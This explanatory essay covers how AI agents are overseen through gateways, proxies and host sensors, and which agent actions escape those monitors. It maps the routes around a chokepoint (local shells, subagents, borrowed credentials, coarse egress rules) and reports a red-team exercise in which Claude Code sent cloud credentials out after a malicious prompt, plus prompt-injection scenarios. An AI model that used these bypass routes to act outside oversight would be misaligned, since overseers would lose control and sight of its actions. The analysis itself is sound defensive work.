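# Chokepoint oversight of AI agents and the actions it does not see

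## What a monitored channel is and which actions cross it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by acting on computer systems. It reads and changes files, runs commands, queries databases and sends messages. Companies now let agents work for hours at a time, and nobody can read every step as it happens. A common solution is chokepoint oversight, which means supervising agents by inspecting, and if necessary blocking, whatever crosses one point. The route through that point is the monitored channel. A server there compares each of the agent's requests with a policy, logs it, and refuses it if the policy forbids it.

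An action that does not cross the monitored channel is not logged, and no policy applies to it. Whether an action crosses the channel depends more on which program carries it out, and on which machine, than on what the action is.

### The agent loop and the places to inspect it

A model by itself only produces text. A program called the harness turns it into an agent. The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request for an action such as running a given command. The harness carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces either another call, which repeats the loop, or a final answer.

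In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) write that the model proposes an action and the harness sets the conditions under which the proposal has any outside effect. The proposal and the action are therefore separate events, and recording one does not record the other. For example, a tool call may request only a run of the test suite, but the test files can start other programs, write to disk or open network connections.

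An operator can put a monitor at five places, including the model interface, the tool gateway and the egress proxy. The model interface is the connection between the harness and the model. All the text that the model receives and produces crosses it, so a monitor there has the fullest record of what the agent proposed, but it records what happened next only if the harness reported it back. The tool gateway is a server between the agent and the tools or networks it uses, and it checks and logs each request. An egress proxy does a similar job for egress, the network traffic that leaves the agent's environment. It can record the destination and volume of each connection, but it can read the contents only if the operator has arranged for it to decrypt them.

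A host sensor is software on the agent's machine that records processes, files and connections. It is the natural tool for monitoring local execution, meaning actions on that machine that cross no gateway. The resource the agent accesses often keeps its own log. For example, a database logs queries and a code repository logs commits. These logs record a request whichever route it took, but each entry is usually tied to an account, which may belong to a person whose credentials the agent is using.

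Gateways vary in how much they do. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a fairly strict one for agents that change cloud infrastructure. The agent gets a list of tools from the gateway and then calls one, such as a tool that applies a prepared plan of changes. The gateway checks the form of the request, adds the agent's identity and the time, and passes it to a separate policy engine. The sample policy has four rules: the agent must have rights to that environment, the plan's hash (a short fingerprint of its contents) must match a registered plan, the plan must not tear systems down, and the time must fall within weekday working hours. If a rule fails, the gateway returns a refusal and nothing runs. Otherwise it queues a job, which a short-lived runner carries out in an isolated space before deleting the space.

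The agent has to go through this gateway because it holds no credentials for the infrastructure. The code is a demonstration, and one of the gaps InfoQ lists is that nothing cryptographically ties the hash the policy approves to the file the runner executes, so even here the check applies only to a description of the action.

### Local and remote tool servers

Requests in that design use the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024, and it is now very widely used. *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, by MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), puts downloads of MCP's main software kits at close to half a billion a month.

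The host, which is the application that contains the agent, creates a client for each tool server, and each client communicates with exactly one server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server can be a local process or a remote service, and the host enforces security policies. The two kinds of server look much alike to the model, since both offer named tools with described inputs, but they are very different for anyone trying to inspect the traffic.

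A remote MCP server runs on the infrastructure of the service behind it and offers an HTTP endpoint, the same kind of address that a web browser contacts, as Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* explains. Requests to the server therefore cross a network, and an operator can route them through a gateway. The July 2026 version of the protocol makes this easier by requiring each HTTP request to carry the method and the tool's name in its headers, so that a gateway can route and authorise requests without parsing the body. In Soria Parra and Delimarsky's example, the headers name the tool, "search", while the search term, "otters", is in the body. A gateway that reads only headers can therefore block a tool but cannot distinguish between uses of it.

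A client and a local server communicate without a network. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client launches the server as a subprocess on the same machine, and the two exchange lines of text over the subprocess's standard input and output. These messages have no header layer, and a network gateway cannot intercept them. An operator can still put a checking program between the two processes, but that program runs on the agent's machine, where the agent may be able to alter it.

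Servers' credentials follow the same split. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and defines a procedure for HTTP connections. It directs local servers to take their credentials from the environment instead, which in practice means settings on the machine. Other programs that the agent starts on that machine may be able to read these credentials. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local servers may also have direct access to the user's system.

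An agent need not use the protocol at all. The programmer Simon Willison writes that interest in it fell once developers noticed that a harness with a terminal and curl, a command-line program for web requests, could do most of the same work more flexibly. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)* (2026), Willison returns to the protocol, partly because its tools are easier to audit and control. Both observations seem right. The same query to an issue tracker appears in the gateway's log if the agent sends it through a remote tool server, but not if the agent uses a shell command.

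### The standard from 1972

Computer security had a precise account of what a single checking mechanism must achieve long before AI agents existed. In 1972, a panel advising the US Air Force studied computers shared by people with different security clearances. The usual defence was a barrier around the machine and its users, but the panel was concerned about malicious users, who have legitimate access and are already inside the barrier. Network engineers later addressed the same concern with zero trust, which grants a request no trust based on its location.

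*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed the reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user or program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and the permitted operations, such as read or write, in the cells. The mechanism that implements the reference monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

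These requirements depend on one another. Anderson reasoned that if the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. A harness that opens files and runs commands without going through the gateway is exempt in this way, and it is not small if it includes a general-purpose shell.

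Anderson's worked example was the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the day, with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program depended on GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with that confinement suspended, so the machine did not always invoke the check. GCOS III would not have qualified as the checking mechanism either, because it and its supporting software ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it a number of times. The design failed because confined programs had an ordinary need, input and output, that they could not meet themselves, much as a coding agent needs a shell.

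Anderson did allow that existing machines could serve for a query system that checked all references to its database and let users do nothing except query. A hidden flaw in the underlying software would still be a risk, but users could reach the database only through the check. The panel did not think anyone could certify the systems then on sale once users could write and run their own programs. The same distinction applies to agents. An agent that answers customers' questions through three remote tools, with no shell and no other credentials, can have a gateway that every request must cross. A coding agent's job is to write and run programs, which puts it in the same position as the users who could program.

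The "always invoked" requirement is usually called complete mediation, a principle dating from 1975 that the system must check every access to every protected object. This includes access during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and the system must be able to reliably identify where each request came from. The principle also makes remembered approvals suspect, such as when a harness lets a user approve a command once for the rest of a session, because authority can change after the check.

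Both formulations apply to some set of protected objects, and leaving that set unstated causes much confusion. The gateway that InfoQ describes may well satisfy complete mediation for the infrastructure, since only the runner can reach the infrastructure, but it doesn't mediate any access to files on the agent's own machine.

### Ten actions and five observers

Suppose a company with an ordinary setup assigns a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent's harness runs on a developer's machine and has built-in tools for files and a shell. The company has a tool gateway in front of remote tool servers, an egress proxy between its network and the internet, and a host sensor on the developer's machine. It runs its own code repository, build server and customer database, all of which keep logs. The issue tracker and the package registry (a public store of reusable code) are outside services, and the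 company can read the tracker's log. Partway through the task, the agent starts a subagent (a second agent that does part of the work) as a separate process on the same machine.

| Action | Model interface | Tool gateway | Egress proxy | Host sensor | Resource's own log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads a source file | Request and contents | No | No | File access | None |
| 2. Runs tests in a local shell | Command and output | No | No | Processes | None |
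| 3. Downloads a package | Command and output | No | Destination | Process and connection | Held by the registry, out of the company's reach |
| 4. Queries the issue tracker through a remote tool server | Request and answer | Request and answer | Destination | Connection | Query |
| 5. Edits a file | New text | No | No | File change | None |
| 6. Starts a subagent | Request | No | No | New process | None |
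| **7. Subagent reads the customer database over a direct connection** | Only in the subagent's conversation | No | No | Connection | Query and account |
| **8. Agent pushes a commit to the repository** | Command and output | No | No | Process and connection | Commit and account |
| 9. The commit triggers a build | No | No | No | No | Build record |
| **10. The build triggers a deployment** | No | No | No | No | Deployment record |
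| Actions recorded, out of 10 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Consequential actions recorded, out of 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The three actions in bold are consequential because they expose sensitive data or change a system that other people depend on. The tool gateway recorded only one of the ten actions, and it was not one of these three. The gateway worked correctly, since it received only one request, which it checked and logged. An auditor who had only its log would conclude that the agent looked up a bug report.

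Little more of the agent's activity passes through the egress proxy, because the database and the repository are inside the company's network. If the model runs outside that network, the agent's traffic to it does pass through the proxy, but that connection looks much the same whatever the model proposes.

The model interface and the host sensor each record eight actions, but they capture different information. The model interface records the text of the database query and whatever the subagent got back, but only if someone collects the subagent's conversation as well as its parent's. The host sensor records the process and its connection to the database, but probably not the rows returned. Neither channel records the build or deployment that follows the push, because a rule on another machine started them. The agent never requested them, and the sensor on the developer's machine can't observe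 the other machine.

Only the resources' own logs contain all three consequential actions, but they may not identify the agent behind them. If the subagent connected with the developer's credentials, the database log records the developer's name. The deployment record probably lists the build server. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance forbids a related practice, in which a tool server passes a client's credential to another service without checking who the credential was for, partly because the receiving service's log may then attribute the request to the wrong source.

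### Coverage and its denominator

Coverage is the share of consequential actions that at least one monitor records:

coverage = (consequential actions in at least one monitor's record) ÷ (all consequential actions)

In the example, the tool gateway alone covers 0/3 of the consequential actions, and adding the egress proxy doesn't change that. Adding the host sensor raises coverage to 2/3. The model interface records the same two actions as the host sensor, so adding it leaves coverage at 2/3. Adding the resources' logs raises it to 3/3. Another monitor increases coverage only if it records consequential actions that the existing ones miss, so the number of monitors is a poor guide to coverage.

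Full coverage would not amount to control, because the measure counts records, and a record may come too late to stop an action, as the deployment record does here. Shi and DiFranzo similarly argue that an approval checkpoint captures consent too late if it comes after a payment is made, a message is sent or a record is changed.

An operator can count the numerator from logs. The denominator is much harder to count, because an action that no monitor recorded is also missing from any count based on the monitors. In the invented case, the example stipulates a total of ten actions, but a real operator with a gateway log would see only one of them listed.

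Comparing the records of two monitors can still undercount an agent's actions. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples, multiplying their sizes, and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. The host sensor recorded eight actions and the gateway recorded one of those eight, so the estimate is 8 × 1 ÷ 1 = 8. This omits two actions, the build and the deployment. The method assumes that each monitor could have recorded any of the actions, but neither could record anything on the build server.

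The fraction also depends on what the operator counts as one action. The test run is a single tool call at the model interface but perhaps hundreds of processes in the host sensor's record. It is also not always clear in advance which actions are consequential. Downloading a package seemed routine above, but if the package turns out to contain malicious code, the download counts as a fourth consequential action. The egress proxy's fraction then goes from 0/3 to 1/4, although the proxy has recorded nothing new.

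The number of actions that cross the gateway can also change unnoticed. InfoQ sets a target of under 100 milliseconds for each policy decision because, it says, slow checks lead to retries, timeouts or direct access to systems that bypasses the gateway. Actions that bypass the gateway are missing from its log, but the log also gets shorter when agents have less to do.

Public documents do not settle which actions cross the monitored channel in existing systems. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other public sources on agents for signs of particular controls. Mediation of tool calls was clearly visible in 40 sources and monitoring traces in 37, but the placement of checkpoints in only 6 and recovery after a bad action in only 2. They chose sources rich in technical detail and claim only what is publicly visible, so the controls in deployed systems could be better or worse than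 these counts suggest. The 37 sources are evidence that monitoring traces exist, but not of what share of consequential actions those traces contain.

An operator can measure what share of an agent's actions a monitored channel records by running a scripted task whose actions are all known beforehand and counting how many appear in the records. The result holds only for the routes in the script. An agent with a shell picks its own route each time and may pick one the script does not cover.

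## The case for one inspection point

In the ten-action example, the gateway recorded very little because the agent had a developer's credentials and direct routes to the database and the repository. Supporters of a single inspection point would remove both the credentials and the direct routes. The agent could still edit files and run tests with no gateway record, but those actions would stay on its own machine. To read customer data or push a commit, it would have to go through the gateway. The deployment would still run on the build server, but only after a push that the gateway had allowed.

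The strongest case for a single inspection point is that an agent can do nothing consequential without the gateway, even though the gateway misses most of what the agent does.

### What one gateway can do

An organisation may run agents built on several frameworks, each with its own safety features. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, argues that it is better to check agents' actions at a shared protocol than in each framework. Agents that use MCP all make tool calls in the same format, so one gateway can apply one policy to all of them, and the policy still applies if a team changes frameworks. According to *Bounded Agents* (2026), an action that the gateway does not admit never reaches the system behind it, however persuasive the rest of the model's output is.

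The obvious alternatives to a single inspection point are a person who approves each step and a model that refuses harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, so the model-level defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the agent from sending the credentials.

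A gateway can also hold the credentials. In credential injection, the agent's request contains a placeholder, which the gateway replaces with the real key before forwarding the request. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes this in an OpenAI product. All outbound requests from the agent's container go through one proxy, which adds a key only for approved destinations. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar design, in which a proxy fetches credentials from a vault and calls the outside service itself. Anthropic did not want to rely on keys with narrow permissions, because that means guessing what a model can't do with them, and models keep improving.

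When the gateway adds the key to an agent's requests, the agent never holds the key and so can't leak it. The agent can still request any action the gateway allows with that key, which makes the gateway's policy more important.

The same separation protects the log, because Anthropic's service keeps each session's record outside both the harness and the sandbox where the agent's code runs. The record survives if either one fails. Finally, an operator can stop an agent by having the gateway refuse its requests. The agent's process may keep running, but it can't affect anything beyond its own machine.

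### A request through aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate host, for which the agent has no credentials. For each tool call, the gateway identifies the user behind it and checks whether that user may take the requested action. Each user has one of four roles: owner, member, guest or system.

Suppose a member asks an agent to summarise a document, and hidden text in the document tells the agent that the owner wants it to run a shell command. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will read. The request goes through these steps:

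1. The member's software signs the message with a secret key that the gateway also has. The signature covers the user, the session, a hash of the message, the time, and a nonce (a random value that is valid only once).
2. The gateway checks that the time falls within a set window, five minutes by default, that the signature matches, and that the nonce is new. It then records the member as the session's active user.
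3. The model reads the document and proposes the shell command. The harness sends this tool call to the gateway, along with the identifier of the member's latest message.
4. The gateway looks up the active user and checks whether that role may use the tool. For a permitted tool, it would go on to check the arguments, such as file paths, web addresses and recipients, and then the tool's rate limit.
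5. Members may not use the shell, so the gateway refuses the call, returns the reason, and adds the decision to its log.

The document may contain a claim that the owner approved the command, but the gateway takes the user's identity only from the signed message. This check would not help if the owner had asked for the summary, because the call would then have the owner's authority, and only the argument rules and rate limits would restrict it.

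Each log entry contains a hash of the one before it, so an edit to an old entry breaks the chain. Someone with full control of the database could rebuild the whole chain, and an operator would detect this only by keeping a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

By default, aiAuthZ returns a verdict and leaves the harness to carry out the call. It can also forward permitted calls itself and add the credentials. This is stronger because a harness that ignores a refusal can do little without the credentials.

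### What the aiAuthZ tests measured

In the main test, Kodathala gave 15 models eight attack scenarios, adapted from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make live agents misbehave. Each model faced each scenario five times, at different randomness settings, and Kodathala recorded an attempt if the model made the dangerous call even once. One model completed only four scenarios. The other 14 refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks, and the most expensive model refused only half.

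The models attempted the dangerous call in 44 of 116 combinations of model and scenario, and the gateway blocked all 44. Each gateway decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with at least a second for the model's response.

The policy denied the dangerous tools to everyone except owners, and the caller in these tests was never an owner, so the perfect score follows from the policy. Kodathala acknowledges this and claims only that the outcome is the same for every model. Every call in the test also went to the gateway, so the 100% measures only how well the gateway handles the calls it receives.

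A second comparison isolates the effect of checking the user's identity. Kodathala ran nine cases from the same study against the full design and against a version with argument rules but no user identity. The full design blocked all nine, and the reduced version blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner also needs, so a rule that ignores identity must allow both people or block both. Kodathala wrote the reduced version to resemble a rival system but did not test the rival's own code.

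The third test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs ordinary tasks with injected instructions. Kodathala ran 20 pairs from its banking section on two models, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. The gateway used a list of known payees to block seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but the list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The share of ordinary tasks that the models completed fell from 100% to 80%. Kodathala accepts that the gateway did more harm than good on this benchmark.

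### A request through the Kubernetes design

Kubernetes is software for running programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for agents that maintain these clusters, and assumes that an attacker already controls the agent. The paper calls the boundary between agents and tools "the most important point of control". In this design, an agent can reach only the gateway, the model, and the service that looks up network names.

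In Podala Narasimha's example, an alert reports a high error rate in a checkout service. A planner agent receives the alert and asks a reader agent to summarise the recent logs. The reader's queries go through the gateway, which gives it read-only access. An attacker might be able to write to those logs, so the planner gets only the reader's summary, marked as quoted data.

The planner then proposes to restart the service. The policy requires human approval for a restart in production, so the gateway suspends the call and shows an engineer the exact arguments and a preview of the change. The approval applies only to that tool with those arguments, and it expires. Once the engineer approves, the gateway forwards the call to a tool server, which holds the credentials for the cluster. The cluster's own interface checks the request again before the restart goes ahead.

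Podala Narasimha deliberately repeats some of the gateway's rules in that last check. Both the gateway and the cluster, for example, block requests to reduce a service to zero running copies. The gateway has more context and can block them earlier, but the cluster's check still applies if an agent gets a credential and bypasses the gateway. *Bounded Agents* likewise adds the gateway to the authorisation each system already does, so even the designers who rely most on the gateway don't make it the only check.

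Code that the agent writes runs in a sandbox with no credentials and usually no outside network access. The gateway does not inspect what the code does there, because the sandbox is supposed to make it harmless. To stop an agent, an operator revokes its identity, ends its gateway sessions, cuts off its network and shuts it down. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the identity is enough even if the agent's process keeps running. The paper reports no measurements of whether the parts behave as described.

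### Local checkpoints and changes of provider

Many developers run agents on their own computers, which also hold their files and keys. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) puts the checkpoint on the same computer. It receives each proposed action and allows it, denies it, or asks the user. By default, it lets an agent read project files, denies access to private keys, and asks the user before letting the agent install system software.

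AgentWall made the expected decision in 13 of 14 tests, taking 0.198 milliseconds on average. In the other test, it refused a deletion in a temporary folder when it should have asked. However, a script sent all the test calls through AgentWall, so the tests measure how well the policy works, not how much of a real agent's activity reaches it. Aravind concedes that protection weakens if significant actions can bypass AgentWall. AgentWall also keeps its policy and log on the agent's machine, which aiAuthZ avoids by using a separate host.

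Majid (2026), in *HGC*, wants a single point of control for a different reason: organisations change AI providers. Under the Host Governance Contract (HGC), the agent proposes actions, and a host under the organisation's control decides on them and keeps the record. In Majid's example, a manager approves a purchase order and the agent then changes the delivery address. The host requires a new approval because the old one covered only the original order. The host then sends the revised order, but the connection fails before a reply arrives.

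The organisation then switches to another provider's agent, which proposes the same purchase under a new identifier. The host blocks it because its record shows an earlier order with an unknown outcome. The host has also cut off the old agent, so the two can't act at once. This works even if neither agent remembers or reports anything correctly. Majid has specified HGC but has not yet reported an implementation.

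### The conditions for a complete gateway

All of this depends on four conditions:

- The agent has no other credentials for the systems that the gateway protects.
- It has no other network route to them.
- Its harness has no built-in tools that can do the same work without the gateway.
- Nobody can take over the gateway or alter its policy.

Majid describes conditions of this kind as deployment obligations, which means that the operator has to make them true.

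Kodathala tested two agent harnesses with their built-in shell, file and web tools left on alongside the gateway. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that scans the harness's configuration and reports overlapping tools. A stronger one is a machine that has none of the host's files and can reach outside networks only through the gateway. The strongest is to keep all credentials at the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it has none to use.

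It is hard to be sure that no path has been missed, even for someone who controls the whole system. Son wrote an operating system and built the gateway into its kernel, the core that controls access to everything else. In the first version of the paper, Son claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths from agents to the system. Son later withdrew the claim and published a new count of 59 paths. Of these, 43 went through a check, 10 were read-only or touched nothing that needed one, and the other 6 reached governed resources with no check.

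The fourth condition gets harder to meet as the gateway does more. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes how the company runs agents in a container with no secrets, behind a firewall, a tool gateway and a model proxy. GitHub's documentation lists all three as privileged components that the design has to trust, and it excludes side channels from its threat model. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) reports authorisation and inspection flaws in the open-source gateway that Podala Narasimha suggests. One had a severity score of 8.1 out of 10, and the flaws have since been fixed.

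Attackers can also target the gateway's software before anyone installs it. In March 2026, attackers published two releases of LiteLLM, a widely used AI gateway, containing code that stole credentials from the machines it ran on. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the releases were available for about 40 minutes, and users of the official container image were not affected. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that the attack may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organisations. The code searched whole machines, so these figures don't measure the risk of keeping keys in a gateway, but such code would be especially harmful in a gateway that holds every key.

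### Whether the failures are only faults of deployment

Supporters can reply that a bypass is the operator's mistake. If an agent has a spare credential or an unmediated shell, the operator should remove that access and keep the inspection point.

This reply seems right about agents with narrow jobs, such as the customer-service agent with three remote tools. Its operator can easily meet the first three conditions and check them automatically.

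Coding agents are a harder case because these conditions conflict with their work. GitHub says that keeping secrets from agents forces a trade-off between security and utility, since coding requires broad access to compilers, scripts and the state of the repository. Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. It first ran local tool servers inside that machine, but moved them out because they were harder to audit there, tended to break after updates, and in some cases needed to reach other programs on the computer. Anthropic's engineers understood the risk but relaxed the isolation so that the product would work. Other operators will face the same pressure, so it makes sense to treat some unmediated tools as normal in these deployments.

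Some failures occur even when the gateway works as configured. In another case involving Claude Cowork, an outside party reported that files could leave through a destination that the egress proxy correctly allowed. The proxy checked where each request was going but not whose account it used, and the files ended up in an attacker's account. The customer had deployed Cowork correctly, and nobody had noticed before the report that the rule was too coarse. Anthropic has since made the proxy reject requests that lack the session's own token. The company now treats an allowed destination as permission to use every function available there.

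The reply is weakest against harm that builds up over several permitted calls. Suppose an agent is allowed to read customer records and email a supplier. Each call passes its check, but together they can disclose the records. Kodathala concedes that argument rules reduce this problem but don't remove it. Podala Narasimha adds that a policy can't judge whether a permitted restart is wise, and that asking a person to decide brings back delay and approval fatigue.

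GitHub's design partly solves the problem by checking a run's changes together. The agent can only queue its changes, and after it exits, the system limits their number, filters their content and removes secrets before applying any of them. This works for changes that can wait until the end of a run, such as a proposed edit to a repository, but not for urgent ones, such as restarting a failing service.

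## How network security moved from perimeters to zero trust

Security engineers had an earlier version of this dispute over company networks. From about 1990, companies connected their internal networks to the internet through one guarded machine, and they liked this arrangement for much the same reasons that operators now like a tool gateway. Under this approach, called perimeter security, companies trusted requests because they came from inside the guarded network. Over the next 30 years, security engineers gave up much of that trust but kept most of the guarded machines. Their reasons are the main historical argument against relying on one boundary, but those reasons apply much better to some agents than to others.

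### The firewall and its soft interior

*The Design of a Secure Internet Gateway* (Cheswick, 1990) describes how AT&T connected its internal network to the internet. A plain router would have let strangers reach every internal machine, and securing one gateway was much easier than fixing every machine behind it. Many of those machines were badly maintained. Around the time of the November 1988 internet worm, a sweep of 1,300 machines at AT&T's Bell Labs found known security holes in more than 300.

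AT&T's first gateway blocked direct traffic between the two networks and passed on only a few services, such as email. It kept the worm out because it did not run either of the programs the worm exploited. But AT&T had a second, unguarded link to the outside. Cheswick says it was luck that the worm did not cross this link. Only a few machines at the other end had a record of it, and they went offline in time.

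Cheswick designed the replacement on the assumption that an intruder might take over the gateway. It consisted of two machines joined by a private link. The outer machine faced the internet and held nothing secret. An intruder with full control of it would still have had only the three services that the inner machine offered it: connections to approved mail servers, logins for users who could answer a cryptographic challenge, and logging.

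None of this made the machines behind the gateway any safer in themselves. Cheswick called the old arrangement "a sort of crunchy shell around a soft, chewy center", and admitted that the new one had limits too. Insiders could bring in infected programs, and somebody could set up another internet link, so AT&T had to keep watching for new ones.

The Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, discussed firewalls at a workshop in 1994. *IAB Workshop Report* (Braden, Clark and colleagues, 1994) records that the subject was emotional. Supporters liked having the security functions in one place because they were easier to manage there. Critics thought firewalls created a false sense of security, and pointed out that insiders, whom a firewall does not stop, commit much of the computer crime in companies. Supporters replied that a firewall was an extra safeguard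 and no substitute for good internal security.

Braden and colleagues thought organisations needed firewalls mainly because they could not configure thousands of machines well. A badly run machine gained a lot from sitting behind a firewall, while the best-run machine gained almost nothing and lost some connectivity.

The workshop also separated policy (deciding whether to grant access) from control (enforcing that decision). In one example, a firewall rejects a user's first packet and identifies the servers that can approve the connection. The user proves their identity to one server, a second decides whether to allow access, and the firewall then opens for that connection only. Zero trust, the alternative to perimeter security, later adopted this division, which is nearly as old as the firewall.

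### The Jericho Forum's case against the boundary

In 2003, security chiefs from large companies founded the Jericho Forum to campaign for de-perimeterisation, their term for moving away from reliance on perimeters. Spencer and Pizio (2023), in *The de-perimeterisation of information security*, interviewed four of the founders. One of them, Paul Simmonds, recalled that in the 1990s the drug company AstraZeneca had 137,000 active internet addresses inside its perimeter and a firewall with about 2,500 undocumented rules. The company did not know what those rules were for.

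*De-perimeterisation* (Simmonds, 2004) argued that most attacks could easily cross a firewall, because companies had to let in email, web traffic and encrypted connections. *Visioning White Paper* (Bleech, 2005), written for the Forum, explained that many other protocols had begun to run inside web traffic. A firewall that allowed web traffic therefore allowed those protocols too, and the type of connection no longer showed what a program was doing. Encryption made this worse, because a network intrusion detector cannot inspect the contents of traffic it cannot decrypt.

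Companies also came to have users and data on both sides of the network boundary. Staff used laptops at home and in hotels, and suppliers, joint ventures and outsourcing firms needed access to internal systems. Spencer and Pizio give the example of oil companies, which had employees on other companies' premises and exchanged data with the firms that carried out their seismic surveys.

A firewall could not help once an infected computer was inside the network, and a single infected machine could do great damage. Simmonds pointed to Blaster, a worm that hit most global companies in 2003, and to a survey that found 30% of PCs had ineffective antivirus software at any given time.

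The Forum also had commercial motives. Simmonds estimated that opening a sales office on the corporate network took one to six months, compared with a few days using an ordinary internet connection. The Forum's members were large customers who wanted suppliers to build different products, so they had reason to present the perimeter as obsolete. Spencer and Pizio note that early defenders of the perimeter were less naive than later accounts suggest, and the 1994 workshop bears this out.

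The Forum proposed putting protection closer to the asset. Simmonds compared this to moving cash in a £10,000 container that protects the money itself, instead of in a £100,000 armoured truck. In the final phase of his plan, each file would carry its own encryption and permissions wherever anyone copied it. Bleech gave the Forum's vision a timetable of three to five years. The designs that companies built, such as Google's, were more modest and mostly put checks in front of applications.

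Hachman (2004), in *Researchers Debate Information Security at Black Hat*, reported Simmonds's view that properly secured data would not need a firewall. Still, Simmonds did not want companies simply to remove their firewalls. In its 2007 "commandments", the Jericho Forum accepted that boundary firewalls might still provide basic protection, but held that individual systems and data would have to protect themselves.

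Securosis' *FireStarter* (2010) called de-perimeterisation a silly idea and many of the Jericho Forum's commandments obvious. It correctly argued that the perimeter was changing but had not disappeared, though this leaves open how far a company should rely on what remains. The Forum closed in 2013, when Dobson and Hietala (2013) announced that de-perimeterisation was an established fact. They meant mainly that the industry now understood and accepted the idea, not that companies had rebuilt their networks.

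### The intrusion at Google and the BeyondCorp design

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010), published on 12 January, disclosed that intruders had broken into the company's corporate systems and stolen intellectual property. Google had detected the attack in mid-December and found that at least 20 other large companies had also been targeted. The intruders apparently wanted the email of Chinese human rights activists. They got into two accounts and saw subject lines and account details, such as the creation date, but not the contents of messages.

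The disclosure is weak evidence about perimeters because Google did not say how long the intruders had been inside or which defence had failed. Google's response is more informative. According to *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*, the attack led the company to start redesigning how employees and their devices reach internal applications.

In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) compare the network perimeter to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge has ready access to everything inside. Google instead treated its internal network as no safer than the public internet. It put its internal applications online behind an access proxy and moved office computers to a network that connected only to the internet and a few basic services, so employees had no more access in a Google building than in a coffee shop.

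Suppose an engineer in a coffee shop opens Google's code review tool:

1. The laptop contacts the access proxy and presents a certificate, which identifies it as a device that the company manages.
2. The proxy does not recognise the user, so it redirects the engineer to a login page. The engineer enters a password and a second factor, and receives a short-lived token.
3. The proxy checks that the engineer belongs to the right group, that the laptop is in good standing, and that both have a high enough trust level.
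4. If every check passes, the proxy forwards the request to the tool. Otherwise it refuses.

The proxy repeats the checks for every request, and the result can change if, for example, a laptop misses a recent security update and drops to a lower trust level. Passing the checks for the code review tool doesn't give the engineer access to the finance system, which has its own rules. On a traditional network, the engineer could have reached both systems after getting past the firewall once.

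The access proxy was itself a chokepoint. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) reports that employees had no other way to reach internal web services, and that Google required all such services to move behind it. This gave Google a single log of all requests and let it change its policy quickly. When attackers could exploit a flaw in browser plugins, Google wrote a rule that redirected outdated browsers to a page with update instructions, and enforced it across the company within 30 minutes.

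The proxy enforced only broad rules, such as one that stopped devices with low trust levels from submitting code, while each application decided whether a particular user could change a particular record. Cittadini and colleagues recommend this combination because a central proxy may not be able to enforce such detailed rules. The proxy also could not apply different rules to requests that differed only in their bodies, although Google could have modified it to do so. A gateway that reads only the headers of MCP requests has the same limitation.

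### How Google looked for traffic the proxy would miss

Google could not move everyone at once, because some programs still depended on the old network. To find those programs, it sampled traffic records from every network switch in the company and compared them with the new network's rules. This gave engineers a ranked list of traffic that the rules would block. They traced this traffic to particular users, devices and tasks, then worked through the list.

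Google also installed a traffic monitor on every user device attached to its network. The monitor had a logging mode, which recorded traffic that broke the new rules but let it through, and an enforcement mode, which blocked it. A device became a candidate for the move once more than 99.9% of its traffic had complied for 30 days, and Google turned on enforcement if the figure was above 99.99%. Another 30 days without trouble was a strong sign that the device was ready.

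This partly solves the problem of measuring coverage. The switches and devices recorded traffic whether or not it went through the proxy, so Google could measure total traffic without relying on the proxy's own log. The method would work fairly well for agents' network connections, but it would not count edits to local files. It also measures traffic rather than consequences, so a device could reach 99.99% even if the remaining 0.01% included the one transfer that mattered.

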